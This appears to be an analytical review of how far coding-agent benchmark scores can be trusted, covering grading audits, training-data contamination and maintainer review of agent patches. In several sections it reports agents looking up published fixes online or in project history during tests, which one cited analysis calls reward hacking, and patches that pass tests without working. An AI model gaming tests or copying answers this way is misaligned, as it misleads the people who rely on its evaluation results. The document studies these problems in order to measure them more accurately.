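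From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong and that resolution rates are about six points too high (6.2 in the abstract, 6.4 in the main text). The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would put the share of wrong patches at about 31%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger correction. Its system writes tests for the parts of a change that the original tests never run. It then creates faulty versions of the reference solution that still pass, and writes tests to catch those too. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the accepted patches from the top 30 agents on Verified (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

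Some of the added tests may be too strict. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before the main experiment and revised or removed tests in 53 of them because the tests depended on incidental behavior of the reference solution. Even the team's leading example is debatable. A Django task asks for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches do not, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. A careful programmer might include the conversion, but the task doesn't obviously require it.

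### TestJack: new tests for each patch

UTBoost and SWE-ABS write their extra tests once per task, so they catch only the errors that a person or model anticipated. PatchDiff examines each patch but relies on people to decide whether a difference is an error, which they often could not do. TestJack, which Yao and colleagues describe, also examines each patch but tries to make that decision automatically.

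It relies on three sets of behavior. B(T) is the behavior that the benchmark's tests check. B(P) is the behavior that the task requires, including anything that follows from the repository's documented behavior. B(G) is everything that the reference solution does. In a sound task, each set contains the one before it:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

In the invented online shop, somebody asks for `total` to take a percentage off the basket. The request covers baskets of every size, but the tests might check only a basket of 100 cents. An accepted patch is wrong if it misbehaves inside B(P) but outside B(T), for example on a basket of 2,000 cents. The reference solution calls its new argument `percent`, a name the request doesn't specify. A patch that calls it `discount` isn't wrong, because it differs from the reference solution only outside B(P).

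To refute a patch, TestJack needs a *witness test*, which has to meet three conditions:

- It checks something that the task requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The patch under audit fails it.

The line `assert total([2000], 10) == 1800` is a witness against the patch that takes off 10 cents instead of 10 percent. The patch with the argument `discount` fails a test that calls `total([2000], percent=10)`, but that test is not a witness, because the request did not specify a name for the argument. The condition about the reference solution guards against tests with the wrong expected answer, which a language model can easily write and the reference solution will usually fail.

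The audit itself has five steps, which a coding agent carries out inside the benchmark's own environment:

1. The agent sets up three copies of the repository, one with the patch under audit, one with the reference solution and one unchanged. If a benchmark test already passes on the unchanged copy, it provides no evidence that the patch did what the task asked.
2. It splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the benchmark's tests cover.
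3. It searches the patch for code that the tests never run, for signs that the code is tailored to the tests (such as a hard-coded answer), and for ordinary faults.
4. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution.
5. It reports what is wrong, which requirement the patch violates and why the original tests missed it.

A second agent then compares the new tests with the task description and discards any that require more than the description does. TestJack refutes the patch if at least one valid test remains.

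If the description only implies a requirement and more than half of the models with accepted patches ignore it, TestJack treats the description as unclear and does not count the failure against the patch. This is practical but a little odd, because it excuses a mistake when enough models make it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may all misread a task in the same way, or may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway.

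They ran the audit on 4,487 accepted patches from 8,862 trials by versions of Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini. The tasks came from Verified, Pro and DeepSWE, with some from two newer benchmarks, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon.

| Benchmark | Trials | Accepted | Refuted | Refuted, as share of accepted | Resolution rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
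| SWE-bench Pro (public) | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied almost two thirds of the accepted patches. It doesn't apply to Verified, where the rate is less than a quarter as high. Task size is one likely reason for the gap. A patch fails the audit if it misses any requirement, and a DeepSWE task can have dozens, so an unnoticed omission is more likely there than in a five-line bug fix.

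Some of the refuted patches are plainly defective. One Pro task requires adding a database column to Navidrome, a music server, to record which image files belong to each album. The only graded test checks that the program detects a file called `cover.jpg` while scanning a folder. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch detects the file but never creates the column, so the server has nowhere to store what it found. Navidrome's existing tests would have caught this, but the benchmark does not run them.

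Other refutations involve finer details. A DeepSWE task asks for a new way of storing cookies in httpx, a Python library for web requests. The benchmark accepted 42 patches, and a cheaper version of TestJack refuted 24 of them. Nine of the 24 crash if a programmer supplies the cookies with a single request, although the task description requires the new store to work wherever the library accepts cookies. Another patch mishandles web addresses that end in a dot. Both are errors by TestJack's standard, but few users would notice the second.

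### How far to trust TestJack's numbers

TestJack audits only patches that the benchmark has accepted, so it can lower a score but never raise it. Yao and colleagues assume that the tests demand nothing beyond the task description, and they say that they do not consider cases where this assumption fails. OpenAI's audits and Aggarwal and Hu's study suggest that it fails quite often. The 36.4% resolution rate for Pro therefore corrects only for suspected false passes, and the true rate could be well above it.

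The method can also miss errors. If the reference solution does not meet a requirement, it will fail any test of that requirement, and TestJack will discard the test.

Another weakness is that the auditor is a language model, GPT-5.5. A witness test is better evidence than a model's opinion, because anybody can run it and see the patch fail. But the model still determines whether the task required the behavior being tested, which Wang and colleagues could not determine for 51 of their 77 patches. Yao and colleagues discuss individual cases in detail, but they do not report how often human experts agree with TestJack's verdicts.

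The results of the cheaper version give some idea of the uncertainty. It audits a few randomly chosen patches for each task and then runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon it cost about $4,000, or 85% less than the full audit, and found 72.4% of the patches that the full audit had refuted. However, it refuted 1,863 patches in total, and the full audit had refuted only 49.2% of those. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear task descriptions, and they classify 29 of DeepSWE's 113 descriptions as unclear. In one of these tasks, the software raises an alert when a website goes down and then counts successful checks until the site has recovered. The reference solution resets the counter before reporting the recovery, while all seven audited patches report the completed count, and either behaviour seems fine.

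Unclear descriptions may not explain everything, since the full audit could also have missed real errors that the shared tests caught. On DeepSWE, both versions refute about 32% of the accepted patches, and at least one refutes about 76%. The published 43.5% lies between these, and I would treat it as approximate.

### Datacurve's check in both directions

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, checked both accepted and rejected patches. According to VentureBeat, the company picked 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's grader accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

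These percentages could have three different denominators. The table shows what each reading would imply for an agent with a reported score of 50%.

| Reading of the 8.5% and the 24% | Share of verdicts that are wrong | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of all trials | 32.5% | 65.5% |
| Shares of wrong patches and of correct patches | 18% | 61.5% |
| Shares of accepted patches and of rejected patches | 16% | 58% |

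VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all the verdicts were wrong, which fits only the first reading. On the other two, the overall error rate is an average of 8.5% and 24%, so it must fall between them.

The correction for the sample is therefore −8.5 + 24 = +15.5 points. An agent that scored 50% would have a true success rate of 65.5%, and its error rate would fall from 50% to 34.5%. About 17% of its accepted patches would be wrong, and almost half of its rejected patches would be correct.

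The same correction does not work for every agent. A model that scores 80.3% on Pro fails only 19.7% of its trials, so false fails cannot make up 24% of its trials. Strong models presumably have fewer false fails because they have fewer failures of any kind. Correcting a model's score would require auditing that model's own patches.

Datacurve also has a commercial interest in showing that a rival benchmark is unreliable. It used a language model to judge the trials, without tests to confirm each verdict. It reviewed about 900 trials per benchmark, but they came from only 30 tasks. One unfair test can affect all 30 attempts at a task, so the margin of error on the 24% could be as large as 15 percentage points either way.

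Datacurve reported 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false fails for its own benchmark. TestJack's refutations on DeepSWE were 19.9% of all trials, more than 60 times Datacurve's rate of false passes, even though Yao and colleagues audited trials that Datacurve had published. The gap probably comes from the methods, since differences in the selection of trials can hardly explain one that large. A judge reading a long patch may accept it because it looks convincing, while TestJack goes through the requirements one by one and looks for an input that breaks the code. TestJack's verdicts are easier to check because they come with a test, but its standard is stricter than many users would apply.

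### Why some audits raise the score and others lower it

Much of the disagreement comes from which patches the auditors chose to examine. OpenAI's audit of Verified began with tasks that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. PatchDiff, SWE-ABS and TestJack began with accepted patches, where the only possible error is a false pass. Wu and colleagues point out that if the patches stay the same and must pass every test, adding tests can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. A lower score after adding tests is therefore weak evidence that the old score was too high, unless someone also checks that the newly rejected patches are wrong.

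Auditors also disagree about what makes a patch correct. SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong if it can't handle a numeric password, because the reference solution can. Aggarwal and Hu ask whether a competent developer could reasonably have written the fix another way. If the original Django tests had included a numeric password, their judges might well have flagged the task as too strict, and the same 25 patches would then have counted as false fails instead of false passes.

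Stricter tests catch more incorrect patches but often reject more correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well model-written tests separate correct from incorrect patches, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. The tests with the best detection score for incorrect patches, 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. The benchmarks' own graders labelled the patches, so some labels are wrong, but mislabelled patches are unlikely to make up half of those labelled correct.

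On Verified, TestJack's audit lowers scores by about six points and SWE-ABS lowers them by about 15 on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests raise them by as much as 12. The range is wider on Pro, where Yao and colleagues' agent scored 51.4%. Removing the patches that TestJack refuted lowers that score to 36.4%, while applying Datacurve's correction would raise it to 66.9%. The two corrections come from different models and trials, so neither result is a good estimate, but an agent that appears to fail half of its Pro tasks could actually be failing anywhere from a third to nearly two thirds of them.

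## How much of a score comes from having seen the answer?

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark score can overstate an agent's skill, because many tasks come from old pull requests whose fixes are public. The model may have seen the fix in its training data, which is called contamination, or the agent may find the published fix during the test and copy it. In both cases the patch is correct, but the agent might do worse on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Cutting off internet access prevents copying but not contamination.

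### Signs of contamination

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one Django task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

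OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to get the models to reproduce them. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed beyond what was in the prompts, and another checked the strongest cases for hints. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact new rule for valid usernames from a Django fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that an astropy fix had deleted, which is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix, since those lines were already in the project.

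OpenAI did not say how many tasks were contaminated, so its examples prove that contamination exists but don't show how much it raises scores. On Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) measured memorization by comparing models' performance on tasks from different sources. A score that reflects skill rather than memorized answers should carry over to a similar set of tasks. In their first test, ten models received only a project's name and the text of an issue, and had to name a file that the fix edits.

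| Source of the issues | Correct file named | Correct, where the issue mentions no file path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 46–56% | 31–47% |

These ranges come from the paper's charts. Its text gives 50–68% for the newer issues and at most 53% for the other projects.

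An experienced Django developer could often name the right file, so a model's doing so doesn't by itself show that it had seen the issue. But if the models had only learned how these projects are organized, they should have done nearly as well on the newer issues. Judging by the charts, they did about as badly on those as on projects outside SWE-bench, which suggests they had seen the particular older issues. They may also have done worse because some of the newer issues involve files that the projects added or moved after the models were trained.

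For the second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked eight models to rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of five-token sequences matched the fixed code exactly (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues.

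In the third test, the models saw only the lines just before an edit. They reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. Liang and colleagues did not repeat this test on other tasks, so it is unclear how many of the matches were short edits that a good programmer could guess.

### How much familiarity adds to the score

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much having seen the answer affects scores by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the program does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent worked on the disguised version, and the grader translated its patch back.

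On Verified, the disguise lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score from 72.8% to 66.8%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but its test covered only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. The agents also needed many more steps, over 80% of which were spent navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

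Misleading names might lower scores by making code harder for anybody to follow. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it, which they take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder. But losing about a quarter of its passes, as the model did on Verified, would mean losing only about five tasks here, and chance could easily hide a loss that small.

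The drops also include the effect of losing general knowledge about a project, such as how Django names and arranges its code. That knowledge is useful for any work on Django, whereas a memorized fix doesn't help with a new bug. The 6 to 14 points therefore probably overstate how much memorized fixes contributed, unless the models could still recognise many of the disguised tasks.

### What a lower score on fresh tasks can show

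The 110 tasks came from SWE-rebench, which, like SWE-bench-Live, keeps collecting new issues so that some are always newer than the models under test. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17% on them, almost 30 points below its score on Verified in the same harness. The gap can't be attributed entirely to contamination, because the disguise lowered the model's score on Verified by only 11 points, and the fresh tasks may be harder or have more of the flawed tests that earlier audits found.

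VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that easier and possibly contaminated tasks had inflated some models' scores. The difference in difficulty could explain the gap by itself. DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines, against 120 for Pro, and its task descriptions are less than half as long. If solving one DeepSWE task were like solving 5.5 Pro tasks in a row, Haiku's expected score would be 0.39^5.5, or about 0.6%, without any contamination.

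That calculation is too simple, because it would predict a DeepSWE score of about 5% for GPT-5.4, which scored 56%, nearly the same as on Pro. It does show that task size alone could explain Haiku's large drop. GPT-5.4's similar scores on the two benchmarks are hard to explain if its Pro result came mostly from memory, although Pro's unfair tests may have lowered that result.

A model's lower score on new tasks shows that its old score doesn't carry over to them, but the cause could be memorized answers to the old tasks or greater difficulty in the new ones. One way to estimate the difference in difficulty is to test an older model that was trained before either set of tasks existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this model scores 50% on the old tasks and 35% on the new ones, which makes the new set about 15 points harder. If a later model, trained between the two sets, falls from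 75% to 50%, the extra ten points may come from contamination, meaning that the model saw the old answers in training. This estimate is uncertain because harder tasks could affect strong and weak models differently.

### Finding the published fix during the test

Agents on SWE-Bench Pro could find the answer on the public web or in their copy of the project, whose later history included the fix.

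Datacurve reviewed roughly 90 attempts per model on Pro and looked for solutions taken from the project's history. According to VentureBeat, these made up about 18% of the passes by Claude Opus 4.7 and 25% of those by Opus 4.6. Gemini models used such solutions in around 1% of attempts, and Datacurve found no cases from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

In mid-2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a larger analysis, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix, mostly from the web. Cursor then removed the project history, blocked the internet except for software packages, and ran the agents again. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

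| Agent | Pro, open → sealed | Multilingual, open → sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | fell by under 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | – | 84.8% → 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | – | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | – | 77.8% → 74.4% |

Opus's score on Multilingual rose by almost 15 points between versions 4.6 and 4.8, but by only six in the sealed runs. More than half of the apparent progress therefore depended on access that Cursor had removed. Some of that access was legitimate, such as reading documentation online. Cursor has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its own model's score fell the most on Pro.

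The score falls much less than the amount of copying would suggest. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on Pro used the published fix, those successes accounted for 55 of its 87 points. Sealing removed only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an unnamed leading model, which had copied the reference solution on 351 solved tasks and still solved 237 of them once GitHub was blocked.

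This may also explain why Datacurve found so much copying by Opus 4.6 while Cursor found almost no effect on the model's score. The instructions could matter too, since Jain notes that agents looked for the answer more often when told to keep working without stopping.

Besides dropping Pro from its index, Artificial Analysis changed its scoring. In August 2026 it began giving zero to attempts that passed by cheating, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Agents can use the internet on the FrontierCode tasks, and the firm uses automatic rules and a judge model to catch those that look up the original fix. It also publishes the share of attempts that lost a pass this way.

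Scoring copied fixes as zero can produce a very different result from preventing the copying. If Cursor had given zero to every retrieved solution, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on Pro, compared with 73% in the sealed test. The 73% is the better guide to how often the model can fix such bugs itself, because the 32% also depends on how often it looked for the answer.

Newer models do very well on Pro without access to the answer. Dan and colleagues sealed a repaired version of the benchmark, and 11 agents scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on it, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. When the network was open, only 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 attempts contacted a code-hosting site. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the repairs removed 89 tasks and clarified many others. The models may also have seen the fixes in training, which sealing can't undo.

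### What each remedy costs

Sealing the test environment is the easiest remedy. Epoch AI, for example, runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all project history later than the issue. These precautions need to apply to every copy of a benchmark. SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from their own files, but Cursor had been using copies made before that change. Sealing also makes the test less realistic, since programmers normally let agents search the web.

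Tasks newer than a model's training data avoid contamination, but only until the next model comes out. Each new batch also tends to be small, and with 110 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Chen and colleagues add that these benchmarks cover a limited range of issues. The fixes are already public, so new tasks also need a sealed environment that keeps the assistant from looking them up.

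Tasks written from scratch, like DeepSWE's, have no published answer at first, but they take much more human work to produce. DeepSWE also runs without internet access, as Epoch AI notes. A project could still add a similar feature later, so Datacurve searched the original projects for matching changes and had found none as of June 5, according to its note *DeepSWE v1.1*. The protection weakens with time, however, because Datacurve has published the full dataset and the agents' attempts, and future models may train on them.

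Private code can stay out of training data and search results for longer. Jain gives this as one reason Cursor prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, where agents can use their normal tools. Deng and colleagues included private company code in Pro for a similar purpose, though scores on such code can also differ for reasons unrelated to contamination. But outsiders can't inspect tasks that a benchmark's owner keeps secret. Researchers found the faulty tests in Verified and Pro because they could read them.

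## Would maintainers accept the patches that pass the tests?

A maintainer may refuse to merge a patch even if it is correct. Hidden tests can't detect this because they only check what the code does when it runs. In a study published in March 2026, METR had maintainers review agents' patches from SWE-bench Verified. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for how strict the reviewers were.

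### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx, and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified, and the models' scores on those 95 are close to their scores on the full set. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

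The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. METR's counts for individual models add up to 265 patches that had passed the hidden tests, and the remaining 31 match a separate check on patches that had failed. METR also included 47 human patches, a random half of the benchmark's reference solutions for these tasks. The projects had already merged all 47.

METR posted each patch as a pull request on a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed, since they could recognise an old change to their own project, and AI-written code has a distinctive style. They also reviewed several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

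Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how far it had come towards being mergeable. METR asked them to apply their normal standards, with two exceptions. The projects' automated checks could not run on the old versions, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Because nobody had told the agents to write tests, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favours the agents.

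### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, although their own projects had merged every one. METR treats 68% as a perfect score and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test results need no adjustment because all the reference solutions pass the tests.

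On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the resolution rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply the averages behind them. If *R* is the resolution rate and *A* the raw acceptance rate, both in percent, then

*R* − *A* = 34.9 and *R* − *A*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives an *A* of about 23 and an *R* of about 58. The same trials therefore have three quite different error rates:

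| Standard | Average success | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 58% | 42% |
| Maintainers, adjusted to the human baseline | 33% | 67% |
| Maintainers, unadjusted | 23% | 77% |

All three count every trial, including those that failed the tests. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed, or 58% after the adjustment.

Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 gives the correct share of good patches if reviewers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the result is too high. Suppose they accept 34% of a model's patches overall, and would accept 10% of its bad ones. The share of good patches, *x*, then satisfies 0.68*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*) = 0.34, so it is about 41%, not the 50% that dividing by 0.68 gives.

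The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a raw 34% could correspond to anything from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Including it would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points, still well above zero.

METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, and the models' scores were again roughly half of their resolution rates. The gap therefore doesn't seem to come only from maintainers being picky about final details.

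### Why maintainers turned patches down

Some rejected patches didn't work, some broke other code and some were poorly written, and the mix changed from model to model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on far more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the maintainers accepted more of its patches. They also found more patches that passed the tests even though their core functionality was wrong. The next model, Claude Opus 4, passed still more tests, but the maintainers accepted only slightly more of its patches. Many attempts that had previously failed the tests now passed them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the best Claude model, but its code quality was much lower than that of the Claude models.

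METR also estimated how long a task can take a person before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Task length at 50% success, by tests | Task length at 50% success, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
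| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The minutes in the last column are rough because the benchmark gives only broad time bands for its tasks, the shortest being "under 15 minutes", so METR had to extrapolate. METR firmly concludes only that the assistants seem able to manage much longer tasks when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers' decisions.

"Poor quality" often means that the agent didn't know the project. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes working patches that ignore a project's conventions, reimplement its existing helper functions and are much longer than necessary. The paper compares the agent to a new employee who starts writing code on the first morning without reading any earlier changes.

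As a remedy, they propose giving the agent practice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt 24 past changes to a private repository, compare each attempt with the version that experts had approved, and keep notes on the differences. It then attempted seven later tasks. In the best of four setups, its patches were 69% longer than the experts' with the notes and 159% longer without them. In another setup, the notes made the patches slightly longer. Seven tasks are too few for firm conclusions, and no maintainer reviewed the patches, but the results suggest that an agent can learn at least some of what maintainers complain about.

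### Failed patches, trends and other limits

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the hidden tests. It checked this assumption against the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers would have merged a failed patch on only one issue (3.7%). METR had not picked these patches at random, and with so few issues the true share could be as high as 19%. Correcting for the 3.7% barely changed the results.

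This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu, who flagged the tests for 23% of Verified tasks as too strict. Both findings could be right, because METR counted a failed patch as a false fail only if a maintainer would merge it. A patch can solve the problem and fail an unfair test but still be too clumsy to merge, in which case METR would not count it.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the resolution rate, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. Without GPT-5, which can be excluded because it was not the top scorer when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the resolution rate.

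The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to say whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise a pull request after review, as those who wrote the 47 human patches could before their projects merged them. Automated checks would also have helped, since an agent can read a formatting error and correct it before a maintainer sees the patch. METR used only one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several generations of models have followed, so the 67% error rate describes agents of 2024 and 2025 working alone on old issues. The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers is a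 better reason for caution about later scores, because they still come from tests that nobody designed to measure quality.

### An earlier and harsher result

The study followed a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* (August 2025). The earlier study used 18 tasks from METR's trial of developer productivity. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, an eight-million-line JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's own staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found that none could be merged as it stood.

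The "none of 15" result is less striking given that 11 of those patches had already failed the tests. Four had passed, and zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 60%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other quality problems, and one had a functional error that the tests missed.

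One of the four passing patches was for a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one. The agent's version behaved correctly, but it counted the characters with its own code instead of calling stdlib-js's existing function, and it added unnecessary type checks. The patch also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average for all four patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the average time that the human authors had spent on these tasks.

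Those estimates matter to anyone deciding whether to use an agent, since a patch that can't be merged can still save most of the work. But they are very rough, because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's patch with the human version, without input from the original authors.

The 2025 reviewers had a stricter list of requirements than the 2026 maintainers, who overlooked missing tests. That alone doesn't explain the difference, since every patch in the 2025 study had at least three of the five kinds of fault. The 2025 tasks were also larger, with human patches changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

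### Maintainers' standards as a benchmark

METR's method takes a lot of work to repeat, because people have to read every new patch. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has maintainers write down their standards once, and a program then applies them to each new model's patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of this benchmark, released in June 2026. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

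The criteria cover much of what the METR maintainers had to judge by eye:

- The software must behave as requested, and existing features must keep working.
- The patch must pass the project's build, formatting and style checks.
- Tests written by the agent must fail on the old code, which shows that they can detect the problem.
- The patch must stay within set limits on which files it touches and how much it changes.
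- A language model judges code quality by answering specific questions about the patch.

Some tasks also use a language model to adapt the hidden tests to the agent's solution, for example when the agent has chosen a different function name. This is meant to prevent the tests from rejecting correct solutions, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainer marks a criterion as blocking if failing it would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Each model attempts every task five times, and the published figure is its average score at whichever effort setting worked best.

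A FrontierCode score can therefore be lower than the share of patches a maintainer could merge. Suppose one agent clears every blocking criterion in 50 of 100 trials and meets 90% of the weighted criteria each time, while another clears them in 75 trials and meets 60%. Both score 45%, but the second produces 50% more mergeable patches. The score can't be higher than the mergeable share, because no patch can earn more than 100%. For a model that scores 45.5%, the error rate by this standard is thus at most 54.5% and could be much lower. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of solutions that clear every blocking criterion, which comes closer to a merge rate, although nobody reads the individual patches before they count as mergeable.

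One of the published tasks, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how strict a blocking criterion can be. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the program. In simplified form, the maintainer wants a warning of two lines to look like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote it like this:

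```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will send half of the warning there and leave the other half on the screen. The maintainer's objection is reasonable, but the patch scores zero on FrontierCode even though many teams would merge it or fix it themselves in a minute.

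The choice of tasks affects the score even more. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which means it scored about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. The same model's results on the same benchmark could therefore make agents look nearly useless for professional work or almost ready to work alone, depending on which tasks are counted.

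Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's grader reduces errors by 81%, but they describe that figure in two different ways. In one place it is a reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another it is a reduction in all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

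### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs that use the internet unfairly, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In October 2026 Cognition released version 2.0, which draws on 55% more repositories than the earlier tasks. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on version 2.0.

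| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
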